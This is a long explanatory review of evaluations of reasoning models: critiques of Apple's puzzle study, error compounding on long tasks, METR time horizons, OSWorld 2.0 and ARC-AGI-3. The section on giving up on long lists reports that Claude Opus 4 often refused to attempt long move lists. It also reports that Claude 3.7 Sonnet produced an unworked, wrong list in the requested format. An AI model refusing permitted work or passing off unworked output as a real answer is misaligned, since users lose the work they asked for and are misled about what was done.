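The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, two actors can cross with their agents, then one pair can bring the boat back to collect another. Repeating this gets all 100 pairs across in 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their own agent, so it can't break the rule. A three-seat boat can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up.

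Gemini's success is therefore good evidence that a long answer does not by itself make a model fail, but not that the model can search for a solution at that size. The trouble with five pairs may simply be that five is the most this boat can get across, so very few sequences of crossings work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues instead say that smaller and larger groups are both easier with the same boat, but by their own rule the larger groups have no solution.

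Lawsen also criticized the Blocks World prompt. Apple originally asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, but accepted any valid one. Apple removed the request for the shortest solution in the later version of the paper. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the original wording. It probably made little difference with four blocks, where DeepSeek-R1 already failed more than half the time.

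### Random choice of tokens

Some critics blamed the randomness in how language models choose tokens. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and Apple had set it to 1. In a list of several hundred moves, one unlucky choice could make the whole answer wrong.

To test this, Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most likely token. It collapsed on smaller puzzles than before, at 8 disks instead of 9 in the Tower of Hanoi and at 4 blocks instead of 30 in Blocks World, so random choice had apparently been helping.

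These runs are good evidence that random sampling did not cause the collapse, at least in DeepSeek-R1, but weak evidence of exactly where the collapse begins. Each puzzle size had one starting position, and at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Repeated attempts at a puzzle therefore add little information to the first, and if the most likely answer contains even one mistake, they all fail.

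Lawsen and Khan et al. also calculate that even a tiny chance of error at each step would make a long enough list almost certain to contain a mistake. The temperature-zero runs do not rule this out, because a model can make mistakes even when it doesn't choose its tokens at random.

### Giving up on long lists

A different explanation is that the models could have continued but gave up. Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave some of Apple's prompts to DeepSeek-R1 and read its chain of thought. On the ten-disk puzzle, the model worked out that the solution takes 1,023 moves, wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", and looked for a shortcut instead.

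Chan found something similar when he reproduced part of the Apple experiment. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct general procedure, then wrote a wrong list of moves without working through them. The newer Claude Opus 4 often refused to attempt the list.

Goedecke argues that as the tower gets taller, the test changes, unnoticed, from measuring whether a model can work through the procedure to measuring whether it can find a way to avoid doing so. This convincingly explains one of Apple's strangest findings, that models think less as the puzzles approach the difficulty at which their accuracy collapses.

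An early first error doesn't refute this, because a list that a model writes without working it out is also likely to go wrong early.

But the explanation covers only part of the results. The examples come from towers of nine or more disks, whereas accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Goedecke reports that on smaller towers DeepSeek-R1 complained that the work would be tedious but then did it. A long list also cannot explain the failures on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle or a 24-move Checker Jumping puzzle. Goedecke later acknowledged that this was the best counter-argument readers had raised. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a wrong answer in the format Apple had asked for, rather than simply declining.

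### A few moves at a time

One way to test this explanation is to ask for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer is long. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this with the Tower of Hanoi, making ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for a fixed number of moves, and started a new prompt from the position it reached. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

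They also had two copies of the model take turns, each seeing the other's latest moves. This worked worse, and the pair began to struggle at four disks. Most of the pair's moves were legal, but the two copies often went back and forth between the same positions without getting closer to the goal.

These results are evidence against the idea that long answers were the only problem. They don't completely isolate the effect of answer length, because splitting the task adds a new difficulty. A model that starts in the middle has to work out the procedure's next step from the position of the disks, while a model that writes the whole solution can follow the procedure from the beginning.

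Su and colleagues had models play one move at a time. The model called a tool to move a disk, and a program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The model no longer had to remember where the disks were, yet its performance collapsed at fewer disks than when it wrote the whole solution at once. Many runs ended in loops. With eight disks, a model that returned to a position repeated its earlier moves about 40% of the time.

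This seemingly damaging result comes from move-by-move runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its thinking mode and DeepSeek V3.1, not the reasoning versions. Su and colleagues did not repeat the trials. They suggest that reasoning models may behave the same way, but they didn't test that.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) provides better evidence because it tested reasoning models and gave them an efficient strategy. In one set of runs, each request contained the rules, the strategy and the current position, and asked for a single move. This generally worked better than asking the same model for the whole solution, so the format of the test affects the result.

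In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time at any step. In Checker Jumping, it was almost always right at most steps but wrong more than half the time at a few. These hard steps appeared when there were 12 or more checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 of each colour, although its hard steps were mostly different. Asking several times and taking the most common answer did not fix these errors, because the model kept giving the same wrong move.

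Pushkin and Abbé got further by having the model predict eight moves ahead when its answers disagreed. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour (195 moves), and GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 of each colour (323 moves) in 80% of runs. The models in the Apple study had collapsed at about four of each colour. Part of the difference must come from newer models, and part from the strategy and the extra attempts.

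The errors at the hard steps are still failures of the models, because answer length can't explain errors in a single move.

### The procedure Apple supplied for Checker Jumping

Giving the models a written procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help them. Critics replied that the models had already memorized the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues answered that a written procedure for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, hadn't helped either, although it left the models with "only execution" to do.

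The procedure in the prompt does not support this answer. It goes through the board from left to right and tries to move each checker one or two squares forward. After each legal move, it repeats this on the new board. When it reaches a board with no legal moves left to try, it undoes the last move and tries another. This is a backtracking search, and the table below shows how much work it takes to carry it out exactly as written.

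| Checkers of each colour | Moves in the solution | Moves the search makes | Moves it has to take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 36 | 21 |
| 4 | 24 | 90 | 66 |

With four checkers of each colour, the search makes nearly four times as many moves as the solution contains. On every board that leads nowhere, it also checks two possible moves for each of the eight checkers, for a total of more than 1,000 checks. A model could reasonably ignore this procedure and look for the solution in its own way.

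A much shorter method exists. With four checkers of each colour, the moves are one red, two blue, three red, four blue, four red, four blue, three red, two blue and one red. Neither colour ever has more than one legal move, so this pattern determines all 24 moves. If Apple had supplied it and the models had still failed, that would have been strong evidence that they could not carry out a simple procedure.

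### Should the models have had tools?

Khan and colleagues at the drug company Pfizer object to the whole design of the test. They argue that models without tools have to write out thousands of steps, when they could have written a program to generate them. In their view, Apple measured an "agentic gap", the difference between working out what to do and having the means to do it.

Their evidence comes from a few conversations about River Crossing. Without tools, o4-mini could not solve the puzzle with five pairs and a boat that holds three. With Python, it solved that puzzle and one with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. On the larger puzzle, o4-mini simulated its first plan, saw that it failed, and switched to moving the pairs together. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also solved the smaller puzzle with Python, but on the larger one it ran a faulty plan and did not notice the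 mistake.

The 20-pair puzzle is a poor example of what tools add, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a version five times as large without them. The five-pair puzzle is a better example, because it is hard and o4-mini solved it only with Python. But Khan and colleagues ran too few trials to estimate how often either model succeeds.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study reasoning, not to get the puzzles solved. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model that writes one may only be remembering it. They compare the models to a student who has to solve an integral by hand in an exam, even though software could do it at once, because the teacher wants to find out what the student understands. They also question whether a model that cannot reliably follow a series of steps could write complex code.

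Chan thinks this sets the wrong standard. People also make mistakes when they write out 1,023 moves, and a sensible person would write a script. He argues that noticing when a program would work better and writing it is part of the kind of intelligence that matters. He also sees no reason to judge a language model alone when people often use it as part of a system that can run code.

The two sides are partly talking about different abilities. But Apple's reply also makes two testable claims. The first is that a model may be recalling a familiar program, and the second is that a model that fails at long sequences of steps should struggle to write code for them.

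### A hidden formula, with and without code

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) reports the clearest test of these points. (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) Models had to recover a randomly generated formula one term at a time. They could not have memorised the answers, because the formulas did not exist before the experiment.

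Each example in the task is a row of zeros and ones with a label that is also 0 or 1. Some of the digits in the row are switches, which turn terms of the formula on or off. Another 12 digits are the data. Each term looks at three of these and equals 1 only if all three are 1. The model already knows the first g terms and has to find the next one. In the examples it receives, the label is

y = a₁M₁ ⊕ a₂M₂ ⊕ … ⊕ a_g M_g ⊕ M_(g+1)

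where M₁ to M_g are the known terms, a₁ to a_g are their switches, and M_(g+1) is the unknown term, which is always on. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

The solver first works out the known terms for each row and cancels their effect on the label. The remainder is 1 exactly when the three unknown digits are all 1. The solver then finds the digits that equal 1 in every row where the remainder is 1. There are 220 possible sets of three digits, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

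Koplow and colleagues call the number of known terms the depth. Increasing it adds calculation but doesn't make the method more complicated. The model always gets 32 rows, and a solver that handles the known terms correctly needs no more rows at greater depth. On average, half of the known terms are switched on in each row, so a solver has to evaluate about 240 terms in total at depth 15, about 2,000 at depth 127 and about 4,100 at depth 255.

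The table gives the number of correct answers from two leading models of 2026, both set to high reasoning effort.

| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

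(Server errors ended four more of Sol's attempts at depth 255. If they count as failures, its score with code is still 88%.)

Without code, both models' accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. This supports Apple's finding, with much newer models and a task without the faults of the original puzzles. The answer is only three digits long, so the length of the output can't explain the failure. The models may still have stopped a long calculation early, which the accuracy scores alone can't rule out.

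When they wrote code, the same models were almost always right, so they must have had a method that works. They also wrote reliable code for a calculation they could not do themselves, which answers Apple's question about how such a model could be expected to program. They are unlikely to have recalled a finished solution, because the task is much less familiar than the Tower of Hanoi, although the programs are short and the prompt gives all the known terms.

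Koplow and colleagues tested whether writing a program helps a model think even if nobody runs it, and found that it didn't help two smaller reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They took cases where a model had used code to find a term correctly at depth 31 and left the program and its output in the conversation. They then gave the model new examples for the next term and told it that it could no longer run code. Even with up to three revisions of its first answer, its accuracy was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than guessing.

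The experiment does not show where between depth 15 and depth 127 the larger models begin to fail, and it has no human comparison. The scores without code show a limit on how much exact calculation these models can do without help. They are not clear evidence of brittleness, because a person with pen and paper would probably make mistakes in 2,000 small calculations too.

### Which charges hold

| Charge against the Apple study | Verdict |
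|---|---|
| Solutions for more than 12 disks did not fit the length limit. | Upheld. Apple removed these sizes. |
| River Crossing with six or more pairs had no solution. | Upheld. Apple removed these puzzles. |
| The Checker Jumping procedure left most of the work to the model. | Upheld. |
| The length limit caused the collapse at eight or nine disks. | Refuted. |
| Random choice of tokens caused the collapse. | Refuted for DeepSeek-R1, the only model tested. |
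| Models gave up on long lists of moves. | Supported for nine or more disks, but it can't explain failures on short puzzles. |
| The Blocks World prompt asked for more than the test required. | Correct, but nobody has measured the effect. |
| The models should have had tools. | Depends on the meaning of reasoning. |

If reasoning means finding a method for solving a problem, Apple's ban on tools hid some of what the models could do. Koplow and colleagues found models that could produce a correct method at depth 255 but scored almost zero when they had to do the calculation themselves. If reasoning also includes carrying out every step without help, the ban was fair, and both the models Apple tested and these newer ones had a real weakness. Either way, the result applies to models working alone, and measuring what they can do with a code interpreter requires a separate test.

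## Do small errors add up until long tasks fail?

Errors add up when nothing corrects them, so an imperfect agent will then fail any task that is long enough. How long depends on the error rate, which has fallen very fast. Since 2023, the best models have gone from completing software tasks that take a person a few minutes to completing ones that take about a working week. In mid-2026, agents did far worse on long office tasks that they had to do through a screen.

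### One mistake in a hundred moves

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that it never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing T steps without an error is then

p^T

The table applies this to the Tower of Hanoi with p = 0.99, or one mistake in a hundred moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
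| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Adding four disks cuts the model's success rate from nearly 75% to almost zero, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. A sudden drop in success therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped reasoning.

The Apple results for this puzzle have roughly this shape. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts, which implies an error rate of about 0.67% per move. At that rate, it would solve nine disks about 3% of the time and would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time. But a model with the same error rate would solve the 11-move River Crossing puzzle 93% of the time, and the models mostly failed it, so p must depend on the kind of step as well as on the model.

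The formula also has an encouraging side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps H at which success falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, while one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

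### An argument about imitators

The worry is older than language models. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave it a precise form in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), which is about programs that learn by copying an expert. Take a driving program trained on recordings of a good driver. If it makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the driver met, we might expect about εT mistakes in T steps. But the first mistake can put the car somewhere the driver never was, where the program has no example to copy, and it may then go wrong at every later step. Ross and Bagnell proved that the extra cost can grow with

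ε · T²

instead of ε · T. For an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is a bound of 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. In a follow-up with Geoffrey Gordon a year later, they let the program drive, asked the expert what to do in the situations it got itself into, and trained it on the answers. This brought the growth back to roughly ε · T under suitable conditions.

The worry that small errors add up was never much of an objection to game-playing agents. The Atari network trained on positions from its own play, including those its mistakes led to. In most games, including Go, a program can also make a poor move and still win. Game-playing agents struggled with long games mostly because they had trouble finding the first reward, so the length objection to reasoning models is largely new.

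The argument that small errors add up fits a pretrained language model better, because pretraining is imitation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that if each token has a probability e of leading out of the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

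That calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a wrong token. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME. If a typical solution took 10,000 tokens and no error could be repaired, the model would have to make fewer than one error per 40,000 tokens to reach that score. The model may be that reliable, but it is more plausible that many wrong tokens don't ruin the solution.

Repairing even some mistakes greatly improves a model's chance of finishing a long task. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of moves but catches and fixes nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it solves the ten-disk tower about 36% of the time instead of 0.003%. So the argument that small errors add up depends on whether the error rate stays constant, whether errors are independent, and above all whether the model can repair them.

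### Models that err more after erring

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes through turn 15. The models in this experiment had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

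Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. One possible reason is that models get worse as their input gets longer, which Golikov and colleagues also saw when they put several maths problems in one prompt. Another is that models make more mistakes when the conversation already contains their own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

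Both effects appeared. When the record was entirely correct, smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When the record contained more wrong answers, accuracy fell further, even for the largest models. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with another one. This is closer to what Ross and Bagnell described than to p^T, and it makes long tasks harder than that formula implies.

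Reasoning models did not have this problem. In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for the correct result instead of continuing the text. The software also deletes each chain of thought after its turn, which may help by making the model reason afresh on the next turn. The second explanation has some support, since removing the earlier turns also helped models that were not in thinking mode.

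The next test measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. When they had to answer directly, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in every 9,800 additions, and Gemini about one in every 540.

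These figures probably overstate how well the models would do on long tasks. A sum can be done in any order and in separate batches, whereas each move in a puzzle depends on all the moves before it. Sinha and colleagues describe good performance on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### A million moves, and a few that always go wrong

If errors are random, asking several times will remove most of them. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues relied on this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into 1,048,575 requests, each for one move. For every move, they threw out answers that looked suspicious and collected others until one answer led every alternative by a set number of votes. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

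Simple probability explains why so little voting is enough. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that all the wrong votes agree with each other, and that an answer wins when it leads by k. The right answer then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of four, the chance that any given move is wrong is about one in 100 million, and the chance of completing the whole tower is about 99%. Without voting, the chance of completing it would be less than 1 in 10^4,500.

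This result shows that a model with a 1% error rate can be part of a system that does a million steps correctly. It is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because people supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves.

Voting also fails if the errors are not random. With p = 0.4 and a lead of three, the formula gives the right answer only a 23% chance, which is worse than not voting. Pushkin and Abbé found hard steps of this kind in Checker Jumping. With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini never solved the puzzle one move at a time. It succeeded in 16% of runs with voting and 56% with their look-ahead method.

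When the model failed at a hard step, it had usually chosen an acceptable move but then copied the new board incorrectly. In the worst positions, o4-mini dropped one checker from a long row of identical red checkers, and GPT-5.2 added an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, since the disks in the Tower of Hanoi are numbered and models rarely miscopy them, but they did not test this.

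A model given only the current board can't recover from such a slip, because it has no record of how many checkers there should be. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Splitting a task into isolated steps protects the model from its earlier mistakes but also removes the history it would need to detect a new one. Starting a little earlier can help: with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right half the time when it started at that step and every time when it started two or three moves earlier.

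With the extra checking, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens to produce a 195-move solution for 13 checkers of each colour, roughly fifteen times as many as when it answered once per move.

### How long a task can models finish?

Most work, unlike a puzzle, has no exact steps to count, so METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them.

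METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR times paid professionals on each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. The model then tries each task six times, with tools. METR fits a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and the time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

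GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a forecaster who works at METR, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

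*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, reports new results on much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

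The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay on the earlier version of the test, points out that only 14 tasks were in the relevant range of lengths, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of those tasks were security puzzles and machine learning exercises, and AI companies deliberately train models in these skills.

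The human times are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

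METR also warns against reading a horizon as the length of job a model can take over. It times people who are new to the task, so an employee who knows the project would be faster. Its tasks also have clear instructions and a definite success condition. In its follow-up work, models did substantially worse when people judged the overall quality of the result.

### Does success have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the p^T argument might describe these results. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive element. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

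S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The formula implies that high reliability requires much shorter tasks. An agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. For GPT-5, those lengths would be 44 minutes and 2 minutes. Ord found that the formula fit METR's early data on AI agents reasonably well, but that people's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks, perhaps because people are better at correcting their mistakes.

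The 99% figure is hard to check because METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short. But other features of the data do not fit a single constant rate.

METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts for about a third of the tasks, failed on all six for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the only factor were a constant risk of failure per minute, it would succeed on all six attempts for at most 7% of the tasks and fail on all six for at most 5%. So for most tasks of this length, the outcome depends more on whether GPT-5 can do the task than on luck along the way.

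Each task could still have a constant half-life, even if it differs between tasks. Average success over many tasks would then fall more slowly than the formula predicts. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the rest have a half-life of 8 hours. Average success is 45% at 2 hours and 25% at 8 hours. A single half-life fitted to the 2-hour figure would predict only 4% at 8 hours. Extrapolating from medium-length tasks would therefore greatly underestimate success on long ones.

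Nguyen and Fithian found a different departure from the formula. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily outside that range. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By contrast, under a constant failure rate, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes would succeed on 95% of 2-minute tasks but only 50% of 30-minute tasks.

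The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of how many steps it has, which may explain some of this. A person may spend 20 minutes looking up a command that a model can produce without looking it up, and those extra minutes add no risk of the model failing.

### Long tasks on a computer screen

In June 2026 a group led by XLANG Lab released *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test on which agents do much worse. It has 108 tasks that an agent does on a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and then clicking, typing or running code. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to claim the expenses of a conference trip. It reads the reimbursement rules, finds receipts in an inbox, checks them against a bank account, looks up an employee number in an old report, and fills in and submits the form.

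Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the strict score counts only tasks where the agent passes all of them. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the partial credit. On the expense claim, one agent submitted the form after 493 steps but made mistakes in a daily allowance and left out some images. It earned 76% of the credit and a strict score of zero.

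Those two averages let us test whether errors are independent. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would complete about one task in 11 million. It actually completed one in five. Mistakes must therefore be heavily concentrated in some tasks and absent from others, much as METR found with GPT-5.

Completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. The table shows the results for two models, then two attempts to fit GPT-5.5's results with a constant failure rate. The fits treat all the tasks in a row as equally long, at 30, 67, 113, 150 or 250 minutes depending on the row.

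| Human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Half-life of 15 minutes | Half-life of 2 hours, but only for 28% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% | 4% | 19% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 12% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

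A plain half-life fits the results badly. Matching the low score on the shortest tasks requires a failure rate so high that GPT-5.5 would fail almost every longer task, yet it completed about one in six tasks of around two hours. The last column assumes that 72% of the tasks are beyond GPT-5.5 at any length and that it fails at a constant rate on the others. This fits well enough. It predicts one or two more successes than GPT-5.5 had in each of the last two rows, a difference that could easily be luck. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can easily fit five points of this kind, so the agreement is weak support for a constant rate.

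The table does show that length was not the main obstacle. GPT-5.5 failed three-quarters of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. The XLANG group classed tasks under 30 minutes as easy for people, but only 11% of these were easy for agents and 44% were hard. In one task, a pop-up advertisement drifts across the screen. A person closes it, but the agent clicks where the close button was in the last screenshot. The group concludes that METR's pattern carries over only partly from software to general computer use.

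All the models the group analysed spent less than 7% of their actions on recovering from and repairing mistakes, and some noticed a problem but did not change course. In a purchasing task where new messages kept changing the rules, agents often stuck to decisions that a later message had overruled. This is the strongest evidence that the no-repair assumption is at least partly true of agents doing realistic work, though the low share of repair actions doesn't show how many errors went unrepaired.

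Some of the failures may come from flaws in the test. A reviewing model, whose labels people then checked, labeled 46 of GPT-5.5's 108 attempts as plausibly affected by a mismatch between what happened on the screen and what the scoring program recorded. The 500-step limit mattered for only one GPT-5.5 attempt, but step or time limits substantially affected 26 of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts. Two people completed every task before release, so all the tasks are possible, but this doesn't show how often a person would pass all 27 checkpoints on the first try.

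Scores on this test have since risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. If these are strict scores, the best result has more than tripled since June. If they include partial credit, they should be compared with 54.8%, and the improvement is much smaller.

### Compounding as arithmetic and as a forecast

Errors compound for every imperfect agent, including a person who copies out 1,023 moves by hand. This does not imply that long tasks are out of reach for language models, because the formula gives a limit only for a fixed p. The claim that they are out of reach is a forecast about how low error rates can go and how well models can repair mistakes.

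The forecast has done badly on software tasks. If we take the half-life model at face value, GPT-4's 4-minute horizon means it had about a 16% chance of going wrong in each minute of human work. A 40-hour horizon means a chance of about 0.03%, about 600 times lower. Even people who expected fast progress guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. A model reached about 40 hours by November, although the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

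The same forecast was still defensible for computer use in June 2026, when none of the four models in the group's breakdown by length finished a task longer than 163 minutes. But there were only 17 such tasks, and a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all of them about one time in six.

In METR's new results, models also fall short on some tasks for what looks like a different reason. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, links these failures to training. It reports that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and is harder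 to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Judging a single argument need not take many steps, so compounding errors are an unlikely explanation for that failure, and a lower error rate per step might not fix it.

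## Can reasoning models learn the rules of an unfamiliar game?

The strongest reasoning models can, at least in short puzzle games. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5% on a set of games that come without instructions, and by November several models had scored above 97%. But one of them, GPT-6 Astra, failed every maze in which it had to work out what a switch does.

### Games without instructions

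The ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a small studio built all 135 by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of real things such as flowers or keys, and tried not to make the games resemble existing ones. They published 25 games and kept the other 110 hidden.

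Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level at first sight. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

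The score rewards quick learning. If a model takes a actions to finish a level and the human baseline is h actions, the level scores

(h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as they did gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level that the model doesn't finish scores zero.

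ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%. A model with a total score below 1% must therefore have failed to finish most of the levels, rather than finished them slowly.

### From 0.5% to 100%

The table gives scores on hidden games, taken from the launch report, ARC Prize's *Results*, and the end-of-year figures in Faisal's article *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). A harness is the program that shows the game to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game.

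| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC Prize's standard harness | Highest score listed, if different |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | Not listed | 99.1% |
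| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller models still do badly. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.8%.

Recordings of earlier attempts suggest what the weaker models lacked. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts by the two models, which had both scored below 0.5%. The models usually identified what an action did but failed to build a plan on it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by the fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by the sixth it had seen another key pour paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture.

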